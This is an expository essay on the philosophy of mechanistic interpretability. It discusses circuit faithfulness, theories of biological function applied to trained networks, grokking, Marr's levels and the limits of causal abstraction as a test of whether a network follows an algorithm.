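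Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. More exactly, the activations *sᵢ* that the explanation implies at layer *i* should be close to the model's real activations *xᵢ* at every layer, for all inputs of the relevant kind.

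The school method of addition shows the difference. Like Haiku, it gives 95 for 36 + 59, and because it gives the right answer for every sum, it is a behaviourally faithful account of Haiku wherever Haiku adds correctly. But halfway through the calculation, a person using the school method has written down a 5 and carried a 1, whereas Haiku has a rough estimate near 92. The same distinction applies to the lender's formula and the two-check program.

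Besides explanatory faithfulness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to compress what happens in the model in a way that helps people understand it. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a printout of all the weights and activations would be perfectly faithful. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more detail than someone who only wants to adjust its behaviour.

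### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

Páez, who denied that numbers passing through a network are causal processes, would probably also object to the word "mechanism". The objection has some force against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. They say that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities, but they also describe neural networks as abstract mathematical objects.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) considers a similar objection from strict mechanists, who require an explanation to include all the physical parts that make a difference. One of his two replies is that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch that leaves out the hardware on purpose. Many kinds of hardware can run the same network, and the differences between them rarely matter to someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer. They do matter if, for instance,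 a self-driving car's chip is too slow to recognise a pedestrian in time.

His other reply draws on the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who allows for functional mechanisms. For example, a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, consists of a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it. People can explain what it computes by describing how these parts work together, even if nobody has built the machine.

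The reply about hardware seems stronger. Machamer and colleagues themselves wrote that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once someone programs it and runs it on a machine. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced one feature with another, they physically changed numbers in a computer, and the model produced a different year. On this view, the feature for 6 + 9 is a pattern in the computer's activity, roughly as a traffic jam is a pattern in the movement of cars. Someone who insists that only the abstract function counts as the model can still reject the word "mechanism", but that is mostly a choice about what to call the model.

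### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A more serious problem is that different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Researchers often look for the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour by itself. Suppose a network carries out a task in ten steps and has two interchangeable components for each step, either of which is enough. Picking one component for each step gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits, all the same size and with exactly the same outputs as the whole network.

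Craver's test fails when two components are interchangeable. Disabling one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who disables them one at a time would conclude that neither belongs to the mechanism. The law's but-for test has the same problem when two fires burn down a house, either of which would have done so alone. Geneticists also face it, because removing a gene may have no visible effect when another gene can do the same job.

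The NESS test suggests that all 20 components belong to the mechanism, because each is a necessary part of some set that is sufficient for the behaviour. The 1,024 circuits are then partial explanations rather than rival ones, since each leaves out half of what the network does. Explanatory faithfulness leads to the same conclusion, because a circuit that omits ten active components doesn't match the network's internal steps. In practice, researchers would have to disable components in combination as well as singly. Twenty components have about a million combinations, and a large network has far too many to test.

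### Several ways to divide a network

Researchers who know every activation in a neural network may still disagree about what its parts are. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1. One researcher describes this as 3 units of one feature and 1 unit of another, while a second describes it as a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so both descriptions match the network exactly.

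Rabiza describes a real case of this kind. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic divided the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. They could change the number of features to get a coarser or finer picture of the same layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the tool used also assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that their effects add up. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, uses single neurons as the parts of its circuits.

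Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's behaviour nevertheless has one ideal explanation, which researchers can approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is more sceptical that a network has a single right decomposition. Biology seems to support this scepticism. An anatomist may divide the heart into chambers and valves, while a cell biologist divides it into types of tissue. Both divisions are correct, and surgeons and drug developers need different ones.

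Some divisions are still better than others. Dividing a heart into one-centimetre cubes would be accurate but would explain very little about how it pumps blood. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, similarly argues that the philosophers' account needs constraints on what makes a mechanistic explanation good. For networks, a sensible constraint is that the proposed parts should let researchers predict the results of new interventions. Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 let them do this on a text unrelated to written sums.

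### Mechanisms too large to follow

A real mechanism may also have too many parts for anyone to understand. Lindsey and colleagues concede that, in their experience, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" would describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and that the diagrams they publish are heavily simplified. An explanation of this size would be too large to understand, like the printout of the weights.

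Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to examine parameters one at a time, because the same patterns often recur. The curve circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. This is encouraging, but it is only one circuit, and people already had a clear idea of what a curve is. Kästner and Crook accept that experiments must determine how far a particular network can be taken apart. They also expect software to do some of the work.

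Grouping the features of one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model instead, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

One test used 100 questions that need an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then answer Austin. The automatic method found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last case the graph contained none. When Patel and colleagues suppressed a group that had been found, the right answer became less likely, and when they doubled the group's activity, the right answer became more likely.

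They also compared the automatic groups with groups people had made for 15 other graphs. A language model was given a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to that group. It succeeded in 67% of cases for the human-made groups and 83% for automatic groups of similar size. This comparison may make the method look better than it is, because language models both wrote and judged the descriptions.

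For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about. An account of addition needs to distinguish "ends in 6" from "is near 36", and a vaguer label would hide both paths. Looking for interesting examples, Patel and colleagues used a language model to narrow 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia sentences down to ten, and found two worth presenting. Software can speed up the search for mechanisms, but it hasn't yet made large ones easy to understand.

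### Tests that circuit studies usually omit

Unlike biologists, circuit researchers can repeat an experiment exactly and change any single number in the network, but they tend to leave out several tests common in biology.

One is recomposition. Biochemists can make proteins in a test tube from purified components, which shows that those components are enough. The hand-made curve circuit is a rare equivalent in neural networks. For Haiku's addition, a researcher could build a small network with only the two paths and compare its answers with Haiku's on all 10,000 sums. Any disagreements would show where the account is incomplete.

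Biologists also learn a lot from diseases and mutations, because a correct account of a mechanism should explain how it fails. Circuit studies mostly start from prompts that the model answers correctly. If the account of addition is right, some of Haiku's wrong answers should have the right last digit but be off by ten, and the rest should be close to the true sum but end in the wrong digit.

Controls are less common than they should be, though Patel and colleagues did compare their groups with random ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a case where researchers already know the answer, as a biologist would to check a new instrument. Blinding is rarer still. Lindsey and colleagues took the useful precaution of choosing their labels before they measured the effects of interventions, but they did not register their hypotheses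 in advance.

Biologists also repeat experiments on several animals, whereas a circuit study often examines a single trained network. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether other models contain the same mechanisms, and Patel and colleagues list their reliance on one model as a limitation. An auditor who has checked a circuit in a lender's network may therefore have to check it again whenever the lender retrains the network.

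## Function and origin in biology and in trained networks

Someone who knows how a circuit works may still not know why the network has it. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a biological trait: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution in the species. The table applies them to birdsong and to the feature for 6 + 9 that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

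| Question | Birdsong | The feature for 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerves and muscles produce the song? | How does the feature change the last digit? |
| Development | How does a young bird learn to sing? | When did the feature form during training? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird? | What does the feature do for the model's predictions? |
| Evolution | How did song arise in the bird's ancestors? | Which data, design choices and earlier models led to it? |

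Training corresponds only loosely to biological development or evolution. It resembles development because a single network changes over time, but it also resembles evolution because the changes depend on success at a task.

Most research on circuits answers only the question about mechanism. For example, the four conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for such research all concern the network as it is, not how it came about. Researchers still often say things like "this attention head is for copying", where an attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. Philosophers of biology disagree about what "for" means in such a sentence.

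### Two accounts of function

A heart constantly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but most people would say it is for pumping, not thumping.

One explanation of the difference is historical. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed this into a theory of selected effects. As Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, explains it, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

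1. Some of the part's ancestors had the effect in question.
2. Parts with the relevant structure had this effect more often than parts without it, and because of that structure.
3. This difference helps to explain why the part exists today.

Hearts with a certain structure pumped blood more often than hearts without it, so the genes for that structure spread. The sound that hearts make did not help spread those genes. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise the selected-effects theory but call it the most widely accepted historical account of function in biology.

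In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that does not depend on a part's history. A part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's function in circulation is to pump. The sound the heart makes contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease, so it has a function in an analysis of that ability. Critics find this too permissive, but the account fits much of physiology, since William Harvey worked out the heart's role in circulation in 1628, long before anyone knew about natural selection.

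According to Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), a theory of function should separate functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait exists, and allow for malfunction. For example, some biologists think zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Stripes also entertain tourists, but that isn't why zebras have them. Malfunction also seems to support accounts based on history. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and Millikan argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that accounts without history deal badly with such cases. Garson accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" in Cummins's sense, so researchers have to make clear which sense they mean.

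If disabling an attention head in a finished model makes the model worse at continuing a repeated passage, that is good evidence that the head is for copying in Cummins's sense. Circuit studies usually provide this kind of evidence, which doesn't show that the head exists because it copies. The two accounts of function also differ if an engineer compresses the model by rounding its weights and the head stops copying. The head no longer has that function on Cummins's account, but on the historical account it still does, and the compression has broken the head.

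The feature for 6 + 9 helps Haiku with written sums and with predicting the year in a list of academic citations. Both are functions in Cummins's sense. But training texts may contain far more dates, tables and volume numbers than written sums. If so, the feature may have formed because it helped with those, and its use in answering "36 + 59" would be a by-product. Studying only the finished model cannot settle why the feature formed.

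### Whether gradient descent is selection

The historical account applies to networks only if training is a kind of selection. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, calculates at each step how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Similarly, the paper argues, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error during training. This is plausible because the configuration's effect helps explain why the model still has it.

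However, natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring. Ordinary training involves one network, and no part of it has offspring. The algorithm calculates an improvement directly instead of trying out rival networks. Millikan's second condition therefore seems to fail, because there need not be any actual parts that lacked the structure and did worse.

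Garson argues that something can have a function without reproducing. His main example comes from the brain. *A Theory of the Epigenesis of Neuronal Networks* (Changeux, Courrége and Danchin, 1973) had already proposed that activity stabilises some connections between neurons while others degenerate. If an experimenter covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, then within months most neurons in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes doesn't have this effect, so disuse alone can't explain it. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. The surviving connections didn't reproduce, but the brain kept them because they carried visual information, and Garson thinks this is enough to make that their function.

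He still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of surviving. Without this requirement, hardness would be a function of rocks on a beach, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. For the same reason, he denies that Hebb's rule creates new functions by itself. The rule strengthens a connection between two neurons when one often activates the other, whether or not any other connection weakens as a result.

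Gradient descent falls somewhere in between. Unlike Hebb's rule, it strengthens a connection because of the connection's effect on the error, but it doesn't require any other connection to lose out. On Garson's view, then, we would have to find out whether the parts of a network compete. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for competition in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3). Such networks arrange the numbers around circles. Many circles would work equally well, each with the numbers in a different order.

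Networks trained on addition modulo 59 started with weak traces of all 29 possible circles, but usually only three to five circles survived training. Circles with larger initial traces survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues enlarged one trace well beyond the rest, that circle survived almost every time. More circles survived in networks with more room to represent each number, as one would expect if circles compete for space. Circles also cooperate, since one wasn't enough for the task but three together were nearly enough.

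This is decent evidence for something like a population inside a network, at least for this task. It also shows that selection for usefulness explains why the network has circles at all, but random starting values largely explain which ones it has.

Roloff doubts that Garson and his supporters have a workable definition of a population. In one difficult case, waves make the harder rocks in a pile grind down the softer ones. The rocks affect one another's survival, yet hardness doesn't seem to be their function. *Functions and Populations* (2024) answers such critics with a revised definition.

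On Millikan's theory, a mechanism that has a function can pass a derived function on to what it produces. Engineers use gradient descent to reduce error, so a head produced by gradient descent might inherit the function of reducing error, even without a population. But it doesn't follow that the head reduces error by copying. Philosophers also disagree about what training selects for. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, whereas animals' ancestors had to find food and escape danger.

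Gradient descent preserves parts of a network because of their effects, though it probably isn't selection in Millikan's original sense. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the word "selection" applies. "The model has this attention head because copying reduced its error" is a causal claim about training, and researchers can test it whatever they call the process.

### Traits that are not adaptations

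Biologists can wrongly attribute a function to a trait even where natural selection is certainly at work. In a 1979 paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided an organism into traits, invented a use for each one, and tried another story whenever one failed. Their best-known comparison is with St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Putting a dome on round arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect created the spaces to hold them.

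Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection is important, but they wanted biologists to consider other explanations too, such as chance or side effects of other changes. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs for something, but that wouldn't show that they became tiny for that purpose. They might have shrunk as a side effect of changes to its head and hind legs.

Saphra makes a similar criticism of her own field in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host. It was hard to see that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's habit evolved. Similarly, researchers who find a neat pattern in a finished network tend to assume that the network depends on it. Saphra suggests several alternatives from biology. The pattern may be a side effect of training, or it may be vestigial,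 like the human tailbone, and have lost a role it once had.

The lender's network could contain a vestigial unit. Suppose that early in training this unit used postcodes as a rough stand-in for income, and that the network later learned to use income itself. The old unit still adds 5 points for certain postcodes, but another unit now subtracts them, so postcodes make no difference to the score. An auditor who disables the old unit sees scores for those postcodes fall by 5 points and wrongly concludes that the lender's decisions depend on postcodes.

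Saphra concedes that observing training isn't enough to support causal claims, which require interventions, and that some claims require no history. For example, a researcher can show that a neuron responds to a certain property without knowing when it began to do so. She proposes repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

### A circuit that forms before accuracy improves

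In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed one circuit through training in this way. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), its accuracy on unseen sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

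They worked out the finished network's method first. It turns each number into an angle on five circles and adds the angles. A possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum, over the five circles, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. Every cosine equals 1 if *c* is the right answer. With a single circle, the best wrong answer would still reach 0.998, so the network could hardly tell them apart. With five, the waves add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

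Nanda and colleagues then took two measurements on the checkpoints. In the first, they kept only these five waves in the output to see how well the circuit worked by itself. In the second, they removed only these waves to see how much the network relied on the circuit for the training sums.

| Epochs | Accuracy on unseen sums | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | It memorises the training sums and doesn't use the circuit |
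| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The circuit forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | The memorised answers disappear |

The circuit therefore formed well before accuracy improved, and accuracy jumped when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Someone who tested only the outputs would have seen no progress for thousands of epochs.

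The history also helps to explain why the circuit replaced memorisation. Memorising already gave the right answer for every training sum, so the circuit could not improve accuracy on those sums. But training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

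On the selected-effects account, the circuit's function is, strictly, to get about 3,800 sums right with small weights. The training algorithm never used the unseen sums, so success on them can't be why the circuit survived. This is an odd result, because people would naturally say that the circuit is for adding any two numbers. A defender of the account could reply that a toad's eye is for detecting flies in general, even though only the flies that its ancestors met affected their survival. That seems reasonable, but it means that selection history alone doesn't determine how broadly to describe a function.

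Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their method. Their measurements show the circuit forming, but they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and they had to understand the finished circuit before they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that researchers still typically work backwards in this way. It adds that the idea of competition between memorising and generalising circuits led to a successful prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network loses the accuracy it had gained on unseen sums.

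### Suppressing a structure during training

Checkpoints show the order in which structures appeared, but not whether one depended on another. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) investigated this for one structure by changing the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. In normal training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly and the model's results on a grammar test improved soon afterwards, both between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

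The model may not have needed this structure. Models with more of it weren't consistently better, and the damage from removing the heads in a finished model could have the same cause as the auditor's mistake about postcodes. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective for attention between grammatically linked words. In other runs they rewarded such attention, or applied the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps. The figures are averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would give 0.50.

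| Syntactic attention | Error in predicting words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model worse at both tasks, so syntactic attention is probably not a spandrel. Chen and colleagues call it necessary for grammatical abilities. That seems too strong, because the model still scored 0.67, well above chance, and they note that it eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs. Words that belong together are also often next to each other, so the penalty may have kept the model from using other useful information besides grammar.

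The brief suppression is harder to interpret. It slightly improved word prediction, perhaps because it gave the model time to learn a different strategy that syntactic attention would otherwise have crowded out, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When Chen and colleagues kept up the suppression for much longer before lifting it, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came. The kitten's visual cortex similarly fails to recover if the eye is uncovered too late. Studying only the finished model could not have revealed this dependence on timing.

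### Evidence for a claim of function

Disabling an attention head shows what it contributes now. A researcher would need at least three more kinds of evidence to claim that the head exists in the model because it copies.

The easiest evidence to get comes from checkpoints saved during training. If the head began to copy long after the model had become good at continuing repeated passages, its copying can't explain the original improvement. Saphra points out that some families of language models, such as Pythia, already come with checkpoints, so this check takes little extra work. A lender's auditor can do the same check only if the lender has saved checkpoints.

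Retraining with changes takes more computation but is more informative. Chen and colleagues removed a structure, but a researcher can also remove only a structure's benefit, for example by training a model on texts in which no passage repeats. If a copying head still forms, it must be there for some other reason. This test seems closest to what the historical account requires, because it changes only whether the effect is useful.

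Comparing models can show whether a result depended on chance. When unrelated species develop the same trait, such as wings in birds and bats, biologists take this as evidence of adaptation. Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that networks learn for modular addition, known as "Clock" and "Pizza", but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether two networks share a trait can therefore depend on how much detail the description includes. Even when models do agree, that doesn't prove the shared structure has a function. Every dome on round arches has spandrels because of its geometry, and a structure might likewise appear in every transformer because of the architecture and not because it helps.

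So far, evidence of this quality comes mostly from small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names grokking as the setting where researchers have tracked circuits most completely. Retraining the largest language models to test each claim would cost far too much, so researchers will have to rely on smaller ones, which may have developed differently.

A credit model is easy to retrain. Suppose the lender's records include a recession year in which many borrowers with missed payments defaulted. The lender can leave out that year, retrain the model and see whether missed payments still add 40 points. If they now add only 15, the original figure came largely from the recession.

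## Levels of analysis and representation in cognitive science

An engineer can describe the lender's network as a way of scoring applicants, as a series of calculations or as electrical activity in a chip. All three can be true of the same loan refusal. Cognitive scientists face a similar choice when they study a mind or a brain, and many sort their explanations by a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982).

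### Marr's three levels

Marr illustrated the scheme with a cash register:

- At the computational level, we say what the register computes and why. It adds prices. Addition is the right operation because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and because neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two batches should affect the total.
- At the algorithmic level, we say how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, start on the right and carry a 1 when necessary, or it might work in binary.
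- At the implementation level, we describe the physical parts. Old registers added with toothed wheels, and newer ones use transistors.

Describing a system at one level does little to determine its description at the others. Two cash registers can produce the same bills with different algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on wheels or transistors. Marr thought that studying only neurons would never explain perception, just as studying only feathers would never explain how birds fly.

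Interpretability methods fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Level | Question about the lender's network | Methods that help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational (what) | Which applicants get which scores? | Surrogates, feature attribution, counterfactuals |
| Computational (why) | Why is this a sensible way to score them? | Documentation of design choices, comparison with repayment records |
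| Algorithmic | What quantities does the network store, and what does it do with them? | Circuit research |
| Implementation | Which multiplications does it carry out, and on what hardware? | A printout of the weights, study of the chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers already know essentially everything, at least formally, about the implementation level of a neural network. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level, because a faithful explanation must match the network's steps as well as its outputs. A surrogate that reproduced every decision would succeed at the computational level but could still use a different algorithm.

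### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods could work out an algorithm from a complete record of the physical level. They applied these methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers fully understand this chip. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two registers. An exact simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

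Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, removing one at a time and checking which of three games still started. Removal made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the other 385. Some of these 385 were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but it would be wrong to infer that they are specialized for that game, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

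The methods that looked for patterns in the chip's wiring and activity did little better.

| Method | What it showed | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Activity of single transistors | Some varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples shown were not directly related to brightness |
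| Correlation between pairs | Very weak for most pairs | Strong coordination across many transistors |
| Average activity of regions | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which is true | In Pitfall, no effect of the accumulator on the registers, although there is one |
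| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to process instructions |

Many of these findings are true, and several resemble published findings about brains. But even together they don't reveal the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, which is how electrical engineering students are taught a processor works.

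Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is very different from a brain. They also point out that starting a game involves many operations at once, and that removing transistors might have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Circuit researchers can choose prompts that require one skill, such as adding two numbers. They can also replace the value that a part holds instead of destroying the part. Destroying a part shows at most that it is necessary, while replacing its value can show what it stores, provided that researchers have predicted the effect.

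### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it as a common language for many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis. Researchers write down the algorithm that they think a network follows, say which activations correspond to each of its variables, and then check whether the two respond alike to interventions. The condition is

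τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is a change to the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. So if we change the network, run it and translate the result, we should get the same values as when we make the corresponding change to the algorithm and run it.

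Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first stores the sum of the first two. We run it on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. In the second run, the stored sum should be 4 + 5 = 9. We copy the activations that supposedly hold it into the first run and let the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would count against some alternatives. If the activations did nothing, the output would remain 6, and if they already held the total, it would be 15. However, the output would also be 12 if the network had stored the sum of the last two numbers, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Using (4, 6, 9) for the second run solves this problem.

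| What the copied activations hold | Output with (4, 5, 6) as the second run | Output with (4, 6, 9) as the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many such swaps, known as interchange interventions, and report how often the output is the one that the algorithm predicts.

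Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task from research on animals and children, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces do, because the members of each pair match, but two diamonds and two different faces don't. Chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not been shown to, and some psychologists argued that it requires an architecture for handling symbols, which neural networks lack. The obvious algorithm checks whether the members of each pair match, stores the two results and compares them.

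One can build a small network by hand that clearly follows this algorithm. If *x* and *y* are the numbers for the first pair, one neuron computes *x* − *y* and another *y* − *x*, with negative results replaced by 0. Both activations are 0 exactly when the objects match, so together the two neurons store the answer for that pair.

In a network that had learned the task through training, no group of neurons stored the answers so neatly. The swaps worked only after researchers used a rotation to redescribe a layer's activations, much as one can describe activations of 3 and 1 as a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. This is good evidence that training can produce the algorithm psychologists had proposed, but it depends on allowing the rotation.

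### When almost any algorithm fits

A function that redescribes activations in this way is called an alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated it may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit practically any algorithm for a task describes any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

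1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm to fit into it.
5. The network solves the task.

The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why this works. Suppose it really stores the sum of the last two numbers. Its activations differ for every input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover all three numbers from them, add the first two and label the result "stored sum". When a researcher changes the value under that label, the map finds activations that make the network output the answer that follows from the new value. All the swaps succeed, but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

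Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, a complicated map predicted the results of over 80% of swaps in an untrained network with random weights. In another test, language models had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. The algorithm for this task stores the order of the names. Complicated maps aligned it almost perfectly with language models that had random weights, and also aligned it with trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps, a class that includes rotations, reached high accuracy only as the largest model learned the task.

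In an older version of this problem, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is acceptable, then ordinary objects such as walls run almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that an object runs a program only if its parts also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger form of the old argument, because its mappings do preserve causal relations.

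They nevertheless keep the broad definition. A researcher with a suitable map can control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that not every such claim is explanatory, because a good explanation should help to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we can expect her to manage shapes and arrows too. An artificial map gives us no reason to expect the same of a network.

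One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. The reply also has a drawback, because "implements" then means very little by itself, and a reader has to check whether a claim to have found an algorithm comes with evidence from new cases.

Researchers could instead allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read linear information, so this is a reasonable guess about what a network uses, but some small networks store sequences of symbols in a form that no linear map recovers. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes testing only structures that linguists have independent reasons to believe in, such as rules of sound and grammar. This would exclude implausible algorithms, but a complicated map could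 still fit a plausible algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

### A carry that the model doesn't need

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations into a single variable. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Swapping the combined variable then changes the output according to the property, as if the network itself had connected the property to the output.

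Their simplest example is the nonsensical rule that sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a model does distinguish men from women and has a direction that makes plural verbs more likely. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers could swap a supposed variable linking the subject's gender to the verb's number.

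A more worrying example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. In the method taught at school, you carry a 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and other researchers had proposed that the model might represent this carry. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the output from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could make swaps like this work on new sums too. Yet when Sutter and colleagues removed the part of the activations the map had picked out, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%.

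The model apparently doesn't need this "carry" to add. The researchers note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop after removing it isn't proof. However, the researchers could also connect the same information about carrying to changes other than ten, which would be strange if the model had a real carry there. High accuracy on new examples of the same kind is therefore weaker evidence than the reply from generalisation suggests, and a removal test is a useful addition.

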